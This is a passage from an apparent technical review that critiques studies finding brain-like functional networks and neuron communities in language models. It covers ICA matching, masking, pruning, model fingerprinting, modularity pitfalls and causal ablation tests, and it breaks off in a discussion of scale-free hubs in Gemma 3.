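They measured similarity by intersection over union (IoU), the number of units that two networks share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. They counted an IoU above 0.2 as a match because such networks looked reasonably similar. Two networks of 50 units must share at least 17 units to match, since 17/83 is 0.205. The table shows the total number of matches for all ten templates.

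| Model | News | Wikipedia | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Nearly every GPT-2 template had matches in every dataset. In Qwen2.5-3B, a few templates had more than 50 matches in a dataset, but over half of the 40 combinations of template and dataset had none. In ChatGLM3-6B, 34 of the 40 had none.

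Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and so have more networks, rather than fewer stable ones, and that ten components from a short text are too few to capture them. This is possible, but the division would have to be very fine. If a model had *N* equally prominent networks and each analysis found ten of them at random, we would expect about 10,000/*N* matches per dataset. ChatGLM3-6B averaged about five, which would imply about 2,000 networks. The real number could be much smaller if some networks are prominent only in certain texts.

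To test the explanation, a researcher could extract more components from longer texts and see whether the matches return. Longer texts are needed because a text of *T* tokens gives at most *T* − 1 whitened dimensions. If the researcher keeps all of them, each token has a direction that isolates it, and ICA can return components that are active at only one token, even when the data are noise. The researcher could also repeat the analysis of the same text with different random starting directions. If the components from those runs don't match each other, the lack of matches between texts is weak evidence about the model.

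Instability is a known problem in brain research. Varoquaux, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2009), in *CanICA*, note that ICA is not robust to mild variation in the data. Varoquaux and colleagues (2010) explain that one component in a dataset can appear as two in another, and say that directly comparing patterns from separate analyses of different people is not meaningful. The usual alternative is to fit the group's networks to each person. For example, *Altered brain activation and functional connectivity in working memory related networks* ran the group analysis 100 times to find stable components, then used regression to estimate each person's time courses from the group maps, and that person's own maps from the time courses. The same procedure would give every text its own version of each template, so no matching would be needed.

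### Chance and a fixed set of units

Chance does not explain the matches in GPT-2. Two random sets of 50 units drawn from 9,216 share 50 × 50/9,216 = 0.27 units on average, far fewer than the 17 needed for a match.

A fixed set of units could explain them more easily. Suppose every network has 50 units and the same 17 appear in all of them. Every network would then match every template, even if the other 33 units were random. High-variance units are likely candidates because a weight in *A* is a correlation multiplied by the unit's standard deviation. For example, a unit with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of only 0.1 with a source has a weight of 5, while a unit with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 has a weight of 0.9. If the threshold is 2, only the first unit enters the network, although the second is much more strongly correlated with the source.

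The match counts in the study suggest that the networks do share units. One GPT-2 template had 208 matches among 100 Wikipedia texts, so some texts must have contained several networks that matched it. For code, there were 1,021 matches. If each text gave ten networks, as the discussion of the results implies, there were only 1,000 networks to match, so some must have matched more than one template.

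Massive activations could produce a recurring network in another way. A signal that is large at the first of 500 tokens and constant elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of about 495, which makes it the kind of signal ICA is designed to extract. The units with massive activations at that token would then form a network in many texts.

Both possibilities are easy to test. The researcher can divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, remove the first token of every text, then rerun the analysis and count the matches again. If most of the matches disappear, the recurring networks were mainly a few dimensions with large values. These dimensions would still be a stable property of the model, but they would not resemble the brain's functional networks, which consist of regions whose activity rises and falls together.

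### Switching networks off

To see whether the networks matter, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for each task and then compared three conditions: no masking, masking a random 15% of units, and masking all the units in ten networks, which made up less than 2% of the total.

| Dataset | No masking | Random 15% | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
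| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |

They also masked the ten AG News networks one at a time. Accuracy stayed above 0.83 for six of them, including the largest, which had 72 units. But masking network 5, with only 36 units, reduced accuracy to 0.575, almost as low as masking all ten. Networks 7 and 9 had 15 units each, but masking network 9 reduced accuracy to 0.675, while masking network 7 reduced it only to 0.848.

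A few units may therefore cause most of the damage. The sizes of the ten networks add up to 366, about 4% of GPT-2's units. If these are the same networks that covered less than 2% when masked together, many units must belong to more than one network. Comparing the units in the harmful networks with those in the harmless ones would help narrow down which units are critical.

Masking a random 15% of units is a weak control, even though it removes far more units than masking network 9. On average, the random sample includes only about two of network 9's 15 units, and a model can keep working after losing some critical units if others remain, as Llama-3.2-1B did. A better control would mask complete sets of matched units, as in a test of hubs.

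Masking damaged the other two models so much that their scores are hard to interpret. With ten networks masked, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 0.719 to 0 on AG News and from 0.844 to 0 on SST-2. Guessing would give about 0.25 and 0.5, so the model had evidently stopped producing usable answers. Even the intact models seem to have had trouble with some of the prompts. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.395 and ChatGLM3-6B 0.107. The benchmark results for these two models also lack a comparison with random masking.

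A more informative example comes from ChatGLM3-6B, which Liu and colleagues asked to summarize a news article while they masked each of ten networks in turn. When they masked the largest network (4,016 of the model's 114,688 units), the summary was still mostly coherent. When they masked another network, with 1,795 units, the model produced only a meaningless fragment. The model wrote a fluent summary with a random 15% of its units masked, or about 17,200. The damage clearly depends on which units are masked, but the example does not show that it matters whether those units belong to the same network.

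### Keeping only the networks

Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping every MLP output that belonged to at least one extracted network and masking the rest. They extracted between 10 and 512 networks. With 512, GPT-2 scored 0.8613 on AG News using 1,606 units, compared with 0.8614 for the intact model. They conclude that about 10% of the units are enough for acceptable performance.

The share varies by task. On AG News, 9% of GPT-2's units gave an accuracy of 0.846. On QNLI, the smallest set that came close to the intact model's accuracy contained 23% of the units. These percentages refer only to MLP outputs, since the attention blocks continued to work normally.

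More networks did not always improve performance. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, GPT-2 scored 0.778 with 256 networks but only 0.609 with 512. The reason may be that the 256 networks contained 2,109 different units and the 512 only 1,409. Ranking the five versions of GPT-2 by the number of units they kept exactly matches their ranking by performance in six of the eight datasets, while ranking them by the number of networks does so in only two.

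The study lacks a control that keeps the same number of units but chooses them without using networks. If the 1,606 units with the highest variance preserved accuracy on AG News equally well, ICA would add nothing to the selection. Keeping 1,606 random units would show how much performance the model retains when no criterion is used to choose them.

Some of the preserved scores are also weak evidence of ability. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.6913 on CoLA when intact, and exactly the same with 64, 128, 256 or 512 networks preserved. A model would get this score by labeling every sentence acceptable.

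### Pruning by functional networks

Pruning saves memory and computation by removing units that a model doesn't need. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, used ICA to decide which units to keep. They changed the earlier method by analysing the gate and up projections inside each MLP block, treating each layer separately, and standardizing the activity of every unit to prevent high-variance units from dominating the networks.

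Liu and colleagues also used CanICA instead of FastICA alone. CanICA is a spatial method that Varoquaux and colleagues developed for groups of people. It reduces each person's data, finds patterns the group shares, and applies ICA only to those patterns. For pruning, Liu and colleagues extracted 128 networks from each group of 40 texts and kept every unit that belonged to any network in any group.

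The strongest competing method was FLAP, which scores units by how much their activity fluctuates and doesn't identify networks. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks and the perplexity on Wikipedia text. Both methods used the same correction after pruning.

| Model and share removed | Accuracy, FLAP | Accuracy, CanICA | Perplexity, FLAP | Perplexity, CanICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
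| Vicuna-7B, 20% | 53.3% | 54.3% | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, 20% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, 30% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, 30% | 50.8% | 49.4% | 23.9 | 25.5 |

CanICA is slightly better at 20% and slightly worse at 30%. It is a competitive pruning method, but the results don't show that keeping networks intact is what preserves performance, since scoring single units works about as well.

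The way CanICA combines networks makes this even harder to show. With 3,200 texts there are 80 groups, which give 10,240 networks per layer. A unit stays in the model if its weight passes the threshold in any one of these networks, regardless of whether the network's other units stay. In effect, the method scores each unit by its highest weight in any network. A direct test would compare removing whole networks with removing the same number of individual units from many networks, matched on score.

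### Recognizing model families

The same group later used functional networks to detect copied models, such as an openly available model that a developer has trained a little further and presented as original. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "functional network fingerprint" that compares how the networks of two models respond to the same texts.

They run both models on ten Wikipedia samples and use CanICA to extract 64 networks from each. For every network, they average the activity of its units at each token, which gives one series per text. They then compute the Spearman rank correlation between every network in one model and every network in the other, and average it over the ten texts. The fingerprint score is the highest of the resulting 4,096 values.

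| Comparison | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned version | 0.95 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Llama-2 descendant trained on a further 700 billion tokens | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | Another fine-tuned version of Llama-2 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Reused weights with added layers | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family, different size | 0.46 |
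| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | Different families | 0.38 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |

The fingerprint separates these groups fairly well. It also works where an older method fails, one that compares the models' internal representations as a whole. The older method gave two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B, a similarity of 0.86, while the fingerprint gave them 0.26.

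Taking the highest of 4,096 correlations raises the score even for unrelated models. Scores for the seven unrelated pairs in the main comparisons range from 0.17 to 0.38, while the lowest score for a related pair is 0.46. With so few unrelated pairs, it is hard to say how often the method would wrongly suggest that a developer copied a model. A score of about 0.55 also may not distinguish copied weights from similar training. Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, which share weights, scored 0.57, but Qwen2.5-7B and its smaller relative Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.54.

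Reordering or rescaling the parameters did not hide a model's origin; scores stayed above 0.98. Liu and colleagues did not test rotating the residual stream, which would be a harder test because a rotation can change which dimensions belong to a network.

The fingerprint is also stable when the input is meaningless. Llama-2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B scored 0.87 on Wikipedia text in one set of tests, and 0.74 on random tokens. Fine-tuned models inherit most of their weights, so many of their units probably respond to a given token much as they did before fine-tuning, whatever those units do. Random sets of units might therefore identify a fine-tuned copy too. Replacing each network with a random set of the same size would test whether the method needs functional networks. Even if it does, a stable signature can identify a model without explaining what the model computes.

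## Detecting communities of neurons

Community detection usually divides a graph so that every unit belongs to exactly one group, whereas independent component analysis allows a unit to belong to several networks at once. Neuroscientists use community detection to find modules in brain networks, and since 2025 several teams have looked for similar groups in language models. These teams use very different information to decide which units belong together, so their communities mean different things.

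### Modularity

Most algorithms judge a division of a graph by its modularity. If the graph has *m* edges, and community *c* has *e*_c edges inside it and a total degree of *K*_c, the modularity is

*Q* = Σ_c [*e*_c/*m* − *γ*(*K*_c/2*m*)²]

The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the community. The second is the share we would expect if the edges were random but every node kept its degree. The resolution parameter *γ* is 1 in the standard definition.

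In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by an edge, each triangle contains three of the seven edges, and the degrees of its nodes add up to 7. Dividing the graph into the two triangles gives *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one community gives 0, and dividing them into the pairs AB, CD and EF gives 0.08.

A higher *γ* penalizes large communities more, so the best division has more and smaller communities. In this graph, a single community scores highest when *γ* is below 0.29, and the triangles start to break up when *γ* is above 2.33.

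These limits depend on the size of the whole graph, which makes *γ* hard to interpret. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, describe an alternative score, the Constant Potts Model (CPM):

*H* = Σ_c [*e*_c − *γn*_c(*n*_c − 1)/2]

Here *n*_c is the number of nodes in the community, so *n*_c(*n*_c − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. The parameter *γ* is now a density threshold. The two triangles stay separate as long as *γ* is between 1/9 and 1, because one of the nine possible edges between them exists and every possible edge within each triangle does.

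### Louvain and Leiden

Six nodes can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and 20 nodes in about 52 trillion, so an algorithm can't try every division of a large graph. The Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own community. It moves each node to the community where the move raises the score most, and continues until no single move raises the score. Then it merges each community into one node and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

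Louvain can produce communities that are internally disconnected. If a node that links two halves of a community moves to another community, the halves may no longer be connected, but moving any one of the remaining nodes may not improve the partition. Once Louvain merges the halves into a single node, it can't separate them. In tests by Traag and colleagues, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

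The Leiden algorithm adds a step before the merge. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and joins them only where they are well connected, so one community may become several parts. It then merges each part, rather than the whole community, into a single node, and can later move these parts separately. This guarantees that every community is connected.

The Louvain and Leiden algorithms visit nodes in an order that can vary, so two runs can give different communities. Modularity is a poor guide to the quality of those communities. On a network of 317,080 nodes, the best modularity was 0.826 with Louvain and 0.839 with Leiden.

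### High scores in random graphs

A graph without real communities can still have high modularity, because the algorithm searches an enormous number of divisions for a good one. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated this effect for random graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance, one can typically find a division into seven groups with about 36 edges inside each, compared with about eight for a random division. The modularity of the division found is about 0.49, even though the graph was generated without communities. *When are networks truly modular?* reports a similar result and concludes that real graphs must be judged against random ones.

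The score also depends on the number of edges. According to an approximate formula by Guimerà and colleagues, a random graph with 768 nodes and 1% of all possible edges has a modularity of about 0.38. With half as many edges, it rises to about 0.60. Raising the correlation threshold removes edges, so it can increase modularity without producing better communities. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reports that the modularity of a large random graph is almost certainly below 3.06/√*d*, where *d* is the average degree, so dense random graphs have low modularity.

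Comparing the modularity of the detected communities with that of random divisions of the same graph is misleading. If a researcher assigns nodes to *k* groups at random, an edge falls inside a group with probability 1/*k*, but the term that modularity subtracts is at least 1/*k*. The average score is therefore below zero, and almost anything an algorithm finds will look significant. The comparison should instead use scores from running the same algorithm on null graphs. If the edges are correlations, the null graphs also need the triangles that correlation creates, as in a test of clustering.

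Very different divisions can also have almost the same score. Suppose a graph of one GPT-2 layer has 2,945 edges, and one separate piece of it consists of two groups of nine units. Each group is fully connected, and a single edge joins the two, so the piece has 36 + 36 + 1 = 73 edges. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that the highest-scoring division never splits a separate piece with fewer than √(2*m*) edges, where *m* is the number of edges in the whole graph. That threshold is about 77 here, so the two groups count as one community even though only one of the 81 possible edges between them exists. This is called the resolution limit, and CPM does not have it.

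If the single edge is missing, perhaps because its correlation was just below the threshold, the two groups become separate communities. But splitting them in the original graph lowers the modularity by only 0.00003. A graph with ten such pairs of groups would have 1,024 divisions that differ only in which pairs are split, and their modularity scores would all be within about 0.0003 of each other. A study should therefore report how often the same units are placed in the same community over many runs and after small changes to the edges.

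### Communities linked by skills

Bhandari and colleagues used Louvain to find communities of weight matrices in Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. They built the edges in several steps. First, GPT-3.5 read up to 100 questions from each of the 174 datasets and chose the skills each question requires from a list of 53, such as working memory, planning, reading and empathy. This gives *S*ᵢⱼ, the number of questions in dataset *j* that require skill *i*. Pruning gives *D*ⱼₖ, the importance of matrix *k* for dataset *j*. They combined the two to link skills to matrices, and then matrices to each other:

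*B*ᵢₖ = Σⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ*D*ⱼₖ and *P*ₖₗ = Σᵢ *B*ᵢₖ*B*ᵢₗ

Two matrices get a strong edge if both matter for datasets that require the same skills. For example, an attention matrix in layer 3 and an MLP matrix in layer 28 may both keep most of their weights when the model is pruned for law questions. The edge between them represents this shared importance rather than correlated activity, so the graph does not measure functional connectivity.

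The communities depend on how the importance of each matrix varies between datasets, and this variation could be small. If each matrix kept a constant share *r*ₖ of its weights across datasets, *P*ₖₗ would be proportional to *r*ₖ*r*ₗ. Modularity subtracts almost exactly this pattern, so no division would score much above zero.

Because the graph was very dense, Bhandari and colleagues removed edges using a partly random method. They then ran Louvain 100 times on the network and grouped the matrices that it most often put in the same community. This reduces the effect of Louvain's randomness, but a different random selection of edges could still give different communities.

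They also built a graph of the skills and compared its communities with four categories from cognitive science: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The agreement was close to chance. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones, stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all models and levels of pruning.

Bhandari and colleagues contrast this with the human brain, where they say skills of the same type tend to be located together. But the skills graph also depends on which skills GPT-3.5 assigned to the same questions. If GPT-3.5 often assigned reading and reasoning together, the graph would link the two skills even if the model being studied handled them separately. A useful control would be to build the graph from the question labels alone. If this produced the same communities, they would not be evidence about the model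 being studied.

In the graph of matrices, the communities had significantly different distributions of skills. This is weak evidence of specialization, because the algorithm had grouped the matrices by their skills. Testing the communities on datasets not used to build the graph would avoid this circularity.

Fine-tuning is a more independent test. Bhandari and colleagues chose datasets that matched each community's skills and trained only the matrices in that community. In separate comparisons, they trained an equally large set of other matrices and all the matrices. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training the matching community changed the weights more than training the other set did, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy.

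The comparison sets were only partly random, because each replacement was a matrix of the same type from one or two layers away, such as the query matrix of layer 11 instead of layer 10. Neighbouring layers may have similar functions, so a skill could be concentrated in one part of the model without giving the chosen community an advantage over the comparison sets. The validation sets also had only 100 questions. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is five percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small advantage.

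### The comparison with octopuses and birds

Bhandari and colleagues distinguish three kinds of brain organization: largely independent parts in the octopus, specialized communities with some connections between them in humans, and specialized communities with extensive connections between them in birds and small mammals. They conclude that language models are most like the brains of birds and small mammals, because the matrices have many links outside their communities and training a matching community gives no advantage.

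They did not calculate any of their measures for an animal brain. Most matrices had a participation coefficient between 0.6 and 1, but dense graphs produce such values easily. If every node is equally connected to every other and the graph is divided into five equal groups, every coefficient is about 0.8. Without values for bird, octopus and human brains, calculated from comparable graphs, we cannot tell which of them the models resemble.

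It is also unclear whether birds and humans belong in different categories, because the pigeon brain has a set of interconnected hubs, as mammal brains do. The paper cited for bird brains, Shanahan's on the connective core, uses a crow to illustrate a hypothesis about brains in general. The fine-tuning result has no counterpart in the animal studies either, since nobody can restrict learning to one community of neurons in a bird's brain and compare the effect with that of training a neighbouring community.

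The evidence supports only the conclusion that, in these models, training the matrices that pruning links to a skill works about as well as training similar matrices nearby. This would be useful for fine-tuning.

### Dividing neurons and texts together

Earlier researchers had looked for neurons that respond to functions chosen in advance, and the sets they found often overlapped considerably. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find the functions instead. They ran three Qwen2.5 models on a collection of instructions and calculated each neuron's average absolute activation on each text. They then standardized these averages so that frequently active neurons would not dominate.

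The algorithm divides the neurons and the texts into *K* groups each, and pairs each group of neurons with a group of texts to form a module. It maximizes the average activation of neurons on their paired texts, multiplied by a measure of balance that falls sharply if any module is very small. Starting from an ordinary clustering, it moves one neuron at a time to the module that gives the highest product, then does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

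With ten modules in Qwen2.5-7B, neurons were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active on their own module's texts than on all texts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the algorithm would probably reach an average below 0.1 if the activations were independent noise and there were 7,000 texts.

It is less clear that the modules are decoupled. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module, even if the neuron is useful for several functions, so the lack of overlap comes from the method rather than being a finding. The balance measure also favours modules of similar size, although one function may need many more neurons than another.

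Yu and colleagues tested how well the average activity in each module identifies the category of a new text, such as mathematics or translation. For Qwen2.5-7B with ten modules, a simple classifier was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% when the best ordinary clustering method formed the groups. With 15 modules, the figures were 82.4% and 79.1%. The method is therefore slightly better at this task, but much simpler groupings provide most of the information about a text's category.

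When Yu and colleagues increased the number of modules from ten to 20, they found separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing instead of one writing module. They interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. However, a language model named the modules based on the texts that activated them most, and those texts also differ in vocabulary. The main experiments do not include ablation, so they show which neurons are more active on certain kinds of text, but not whether the model needs those neurons to process it.

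### Neurons that matter for the same predictions

Shilov and colleagues built their graph from influence rather than activity. At the last token of each of ten million prompts, they scored every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by the product of activation and gradient described earlier. They checked this score against arithmetic neurons that another team had found by a different method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 61% of the known neurons for addition and 93% of those for questions about weekdays.

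They selected the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for every prompt and counted how often each pair appeared together. They excluded the last two layers, where influence was spread over more neurons. The prompts came from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, with smaller amounts of other material such as computer code.

Raw counts would favour popular neurons, which often appear together by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted each count to a *z*-score that takes the neurons' individual frequencies into account. They do not give the exact formula. A common choice treats the frequencies as fixed:

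*z* = (*n*ᵢⱼ − *Np*ᵢ*p*ⱼ) / √[*Np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)]

*N* is the number of prompts, *p*ᵢ is the share of prompts on which neuron *i* is selected, and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of prompts on which neurons *i* and *j* are both selected. The table shows two invented pairs of neurons over ten million prompts.

| | Each selected on 1% | Each selected on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected together | 1,000 | 400,000 |
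| Observed together | 1,500 | 401,500 |
| Standard deviation | 31 | 506 |
| *z* | 16 | 3 |

The second pair has three times as many extra co-occurrences but a much lower score. Another common formula treats every prompt as an independent chance for the pair to appear, and gives scores of about 16 for the first pair and 2.4 for the second. Shilov and colleagues required a *z*-score of at least 8, so only the first pair would get an edge under either formula.

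They also required at least five co-occurrences, which matters for rarely selected neurons. If two neurons are each selected on only 100 of the ten million prompts, a single shared prompt gives a *z*-score of about 32.

With the fixed-frequency formula, *z* is √*N* times the Pearson correlation between two series of ones and zeros that record when each neuron is selected. For ten million prompts, √*N* is about 3,162, so a *z*-score of 8 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0025. Differences between types of text can easily produce a correlation of this size. Suppose mathematical texts make up a quarter of the prompts, and two neurons are each selected on 2% of these and 0.5% of the others. Even if the neurons are selected independently within each type of text, their *z*-score is about 15.

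The next step removes many such weak links. Shilov and colleagues used Leiden with the CPM score and six values of *γ* between 32 and 1,024. Because the edge weights are *z*-scores, a community's average *z*-score over all its pairs should be at least *γ*. A group of neurons linked only by a shared preference for mathematics, with *z*-scores of about 15, would not stay together even at the lowest *γ*. The researchers kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

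### Three causal tests

Shilov and colleagues then tested the communities on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token. They measured the effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original prediction *p* and the new one *q*:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the result is 0 if the predictions are identical. If the model was originally certain of one token and the logarithm is natural, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means it fell to 50%.

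A community *C* explains a prompt if it passes all three tests for the same set of layers, *S*. Seventeen "always-on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, are not part of any community and remain active in every test.

| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The neurons of *C* in *S* | *D*(*p* ‖ *p* without *C*) ≥ 0.7 |
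| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in *S* except the always-on ones | *D*(*p* ‖ *p* without *S*) ≥ 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons in *S* except *C* and the always-on ones | *D*(*p* ‖ *p* with only *C* in *S*) ≤ 0.2 |

The layer test is needed because some layers hardly affect some predictions. Removing almost everything from such a layer would leave the prediction unchanged, so any community in it would seem sufficient.

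These tests avoid several problems of the hub ablations. Massive activations usually occur at the first token, so an intervention at the last token of a longer prompt doesn't change them. The sufficiency test also requires the model to give nearly the same prediction as before, which a badly damaged model could not do. But zeroing a neuron still removes any constant contribution it makes.

### Six neurons for "an"

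One community has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. After "an", they make the model favour words that begin with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they chose regardless of whether the community had passed the tests on those prompts.

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
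|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers were enough to keep the prediction almost unchanged. Removing six random neurons had little effect. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the community's six neurons it predicts "crucial". "Crucial" still fits the meaning of the sentence, which suggests that the community affects whether the model predicts a word that follows "a" or "an", rather than whether the word fits the topic.

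Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in those layers. Perhaps the other neurons bias the model towards words that begin with a consonant, and the six normally counteract them.

To test how the six neurons interact, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests and tried all 64 combinations of its neurons. With none of them, the average divergence was 4.56. The layer 14 neuron alone reduced the divergence to 0.68, and adding the layer 5 neuron reduced it to 0.07, about as low as with all six. Yet removing the layer 14 neuron from the full community made almost no difference, because the others could replace it, as with the critical units in Llama-3.2-1B.

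Other communities depend on a single member. One community of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from the filename Delta.exe. Removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much the communities explain

At least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. The share was 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required a single community to explain at least four layers, and 3.3% for at least 12. These figures refer only to the MLP neurons in the layers concerned. The attention blocks and all other layers worked normally, so the communities explain only part of each prediction.

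Each community also has many chances to pass, since it needs only one success among all the unbroken stretches of its list of layers. A list of 15 layers has 120 such stretches. To provide a baseline, Shilov and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with one million prompts, in which they shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. This preserved the size of every community and the layers it covered. The shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones.

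Some of that 2.91% probably comes from single neurons that are strong enough to pass the tests whichever neurons they are grouped with. The difference of seven percentage points is better evidence that the right neurons were grouped together.

A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by function. It found that 42% dealt with fixed phrases such as "each other", and another 20% suppressed a particular word. Only 3% dealt with grammar, but these covered 15% of the explained prompts, because rules such as the one for "an" apply often. Another 4% dealt with retrieval and computation, including arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues caution that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

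The method can't find groups of neurons that work across several tokens, since it analyzes only the last token. Leiden also assigns each neuron to only one community at each resolution. Using six resolutions partly makes up for this. Together they explained almost twice as many prompts as the best single resolution, which explained 5.7%.

The most important result for functional connectivity is a comparison of ways to select the neurons. In the smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with other scores.

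| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |

Communities of neurons that were strongly active together explained slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled communities did. The comparison favours gradients because they estimate the same kind of effect that the tests measure. The shuffled communities also had an advantage because they consisted of neurons that the gradient method had already found to be influential. Even so, when Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by activity alone, they missed most of the groups they found by combining activity and influence.

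## Judging claims of brain-like organization

Researchers who call a language model brain-like may mean any of three things. The first is that a graph of the model's units has the same summary statistics as a graph of brain regions. The second is that the model divides its work as the brain does, with one set of units for grammar and another for arithmetic. The third is that the model's activity predicts the brain activity of people who hear or read the same text.

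| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Same statistics | Similar values in comparable graphs of a model and a brain, both clearly different from null models | The way researchers built the graphs |
| Same division of functions | Ablating one set of units impairs one kind of task and spares the others | Shared vocabulary or answer format; general damage |
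| Prediction of brain recordings | Accurate prediction of new recordings, beyond what simple properties of the text predict | The text itself, which affects both systems |

Evidence that a model resembles the brain in one way does not establish that it resembles the brain in another. A network of airports could have the same clustering as the cortex without processing any language, and a model could predict brain recordings well even if every unit took part in every task.

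### The small-world index

A common summary statistic is the small-world index:

*σ* = (*C*/*C*_rand) / (*L*/*L*_rand)

*C* is the average clustering coefficient, *L* is the mean path length, and *C*_rand and *L*_rand are their averages over random graphs with the same number of nodes and edges. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper about applying network neuroscience to transformers, adds that researchers must state how they treat disconnected graphs, where some pairs of nodes have no path between them.

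Simulations by Hlinka and colleagues showed that correlation can raise the index well above 1 even in a randomly wired system. The index also depends on the size of the graph. In a random graph with *n* nodes and an average degree of *k*, the clustering coefficient is about *k*/(*n* − 1). Suppose that two graphs both have a clustering coefficient of 0.3, an average degree of 20 and the same path lengths as random graphs. The index is about 1.5 if the graph has 100 nodes and about 246 if it has 16,384. Researchers who compare a model with a brain therefore need graphs of the same size and density.

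The choice of measurement points can also make a network appear to be a small world. *From brain to earth and climate systems* (Bialonski, Horstmann and Lehnertz, 2010) showed this with simulations. Other researchers had reported small worlds in recordings of brains, earthquakes and the weather, where nearby sensors often pick up the same activity.

Suppose that 100 independent sources form a ring, and each of 100 sensors records the sum of five neighbouring sources. Adjacent sensors share four sources, so they correlate at 0.8. The correlation falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for sensors two, three and four places apart. If correlations above 0.3 count as edges, each sensor is connected to its six nearest neighbours. The clustering coefficient is then 0.60, compared with 0.06 in a random graph, and the mean path length is 8.8, compared with about 2.8. The small-world index is therefore about 3,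 even though the sources are independent and the paths are three times as long as in a random graph.

Transcoder features could overlap in a similar way. If a transcoder has separate features for years, months and dates in general, all three may respond to the same tokens. The edges between them would then reflect how finely the transcoder divides a topic.

### Four cortical signatures in Gemma 3

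Deng and Jin make a strong statistical claim that two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, have four properties of cortical networks: small-world structure, communities, scale-free hubs, and a dissociation between structural and functional connectivity. They built each network by connecting transcoder features that were active together in a million tokens of educational web text.

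Deng and Jin's abstract describes the values as quantitatively similar to those of the cortex, but it does not give these values, identify the cortical data or the null models, or mention an untrained control. Without this information, readers cannot tell how close the match is or how surprising it should be.

The scale-free hubs, for instance, could come from how often features are active. In a scale-free network, the number of nodes with degree *k* falls roughly as a power of *k*, so most nodes have few connections and a handful have very many. Suppose that feature *i* is active on a share *p*ᵢ of *N* tokens, independently of all other features. Its expected number of co-activations with the rest is

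*N* · *p*ᵢ · Σⱼ *p*ⱼ

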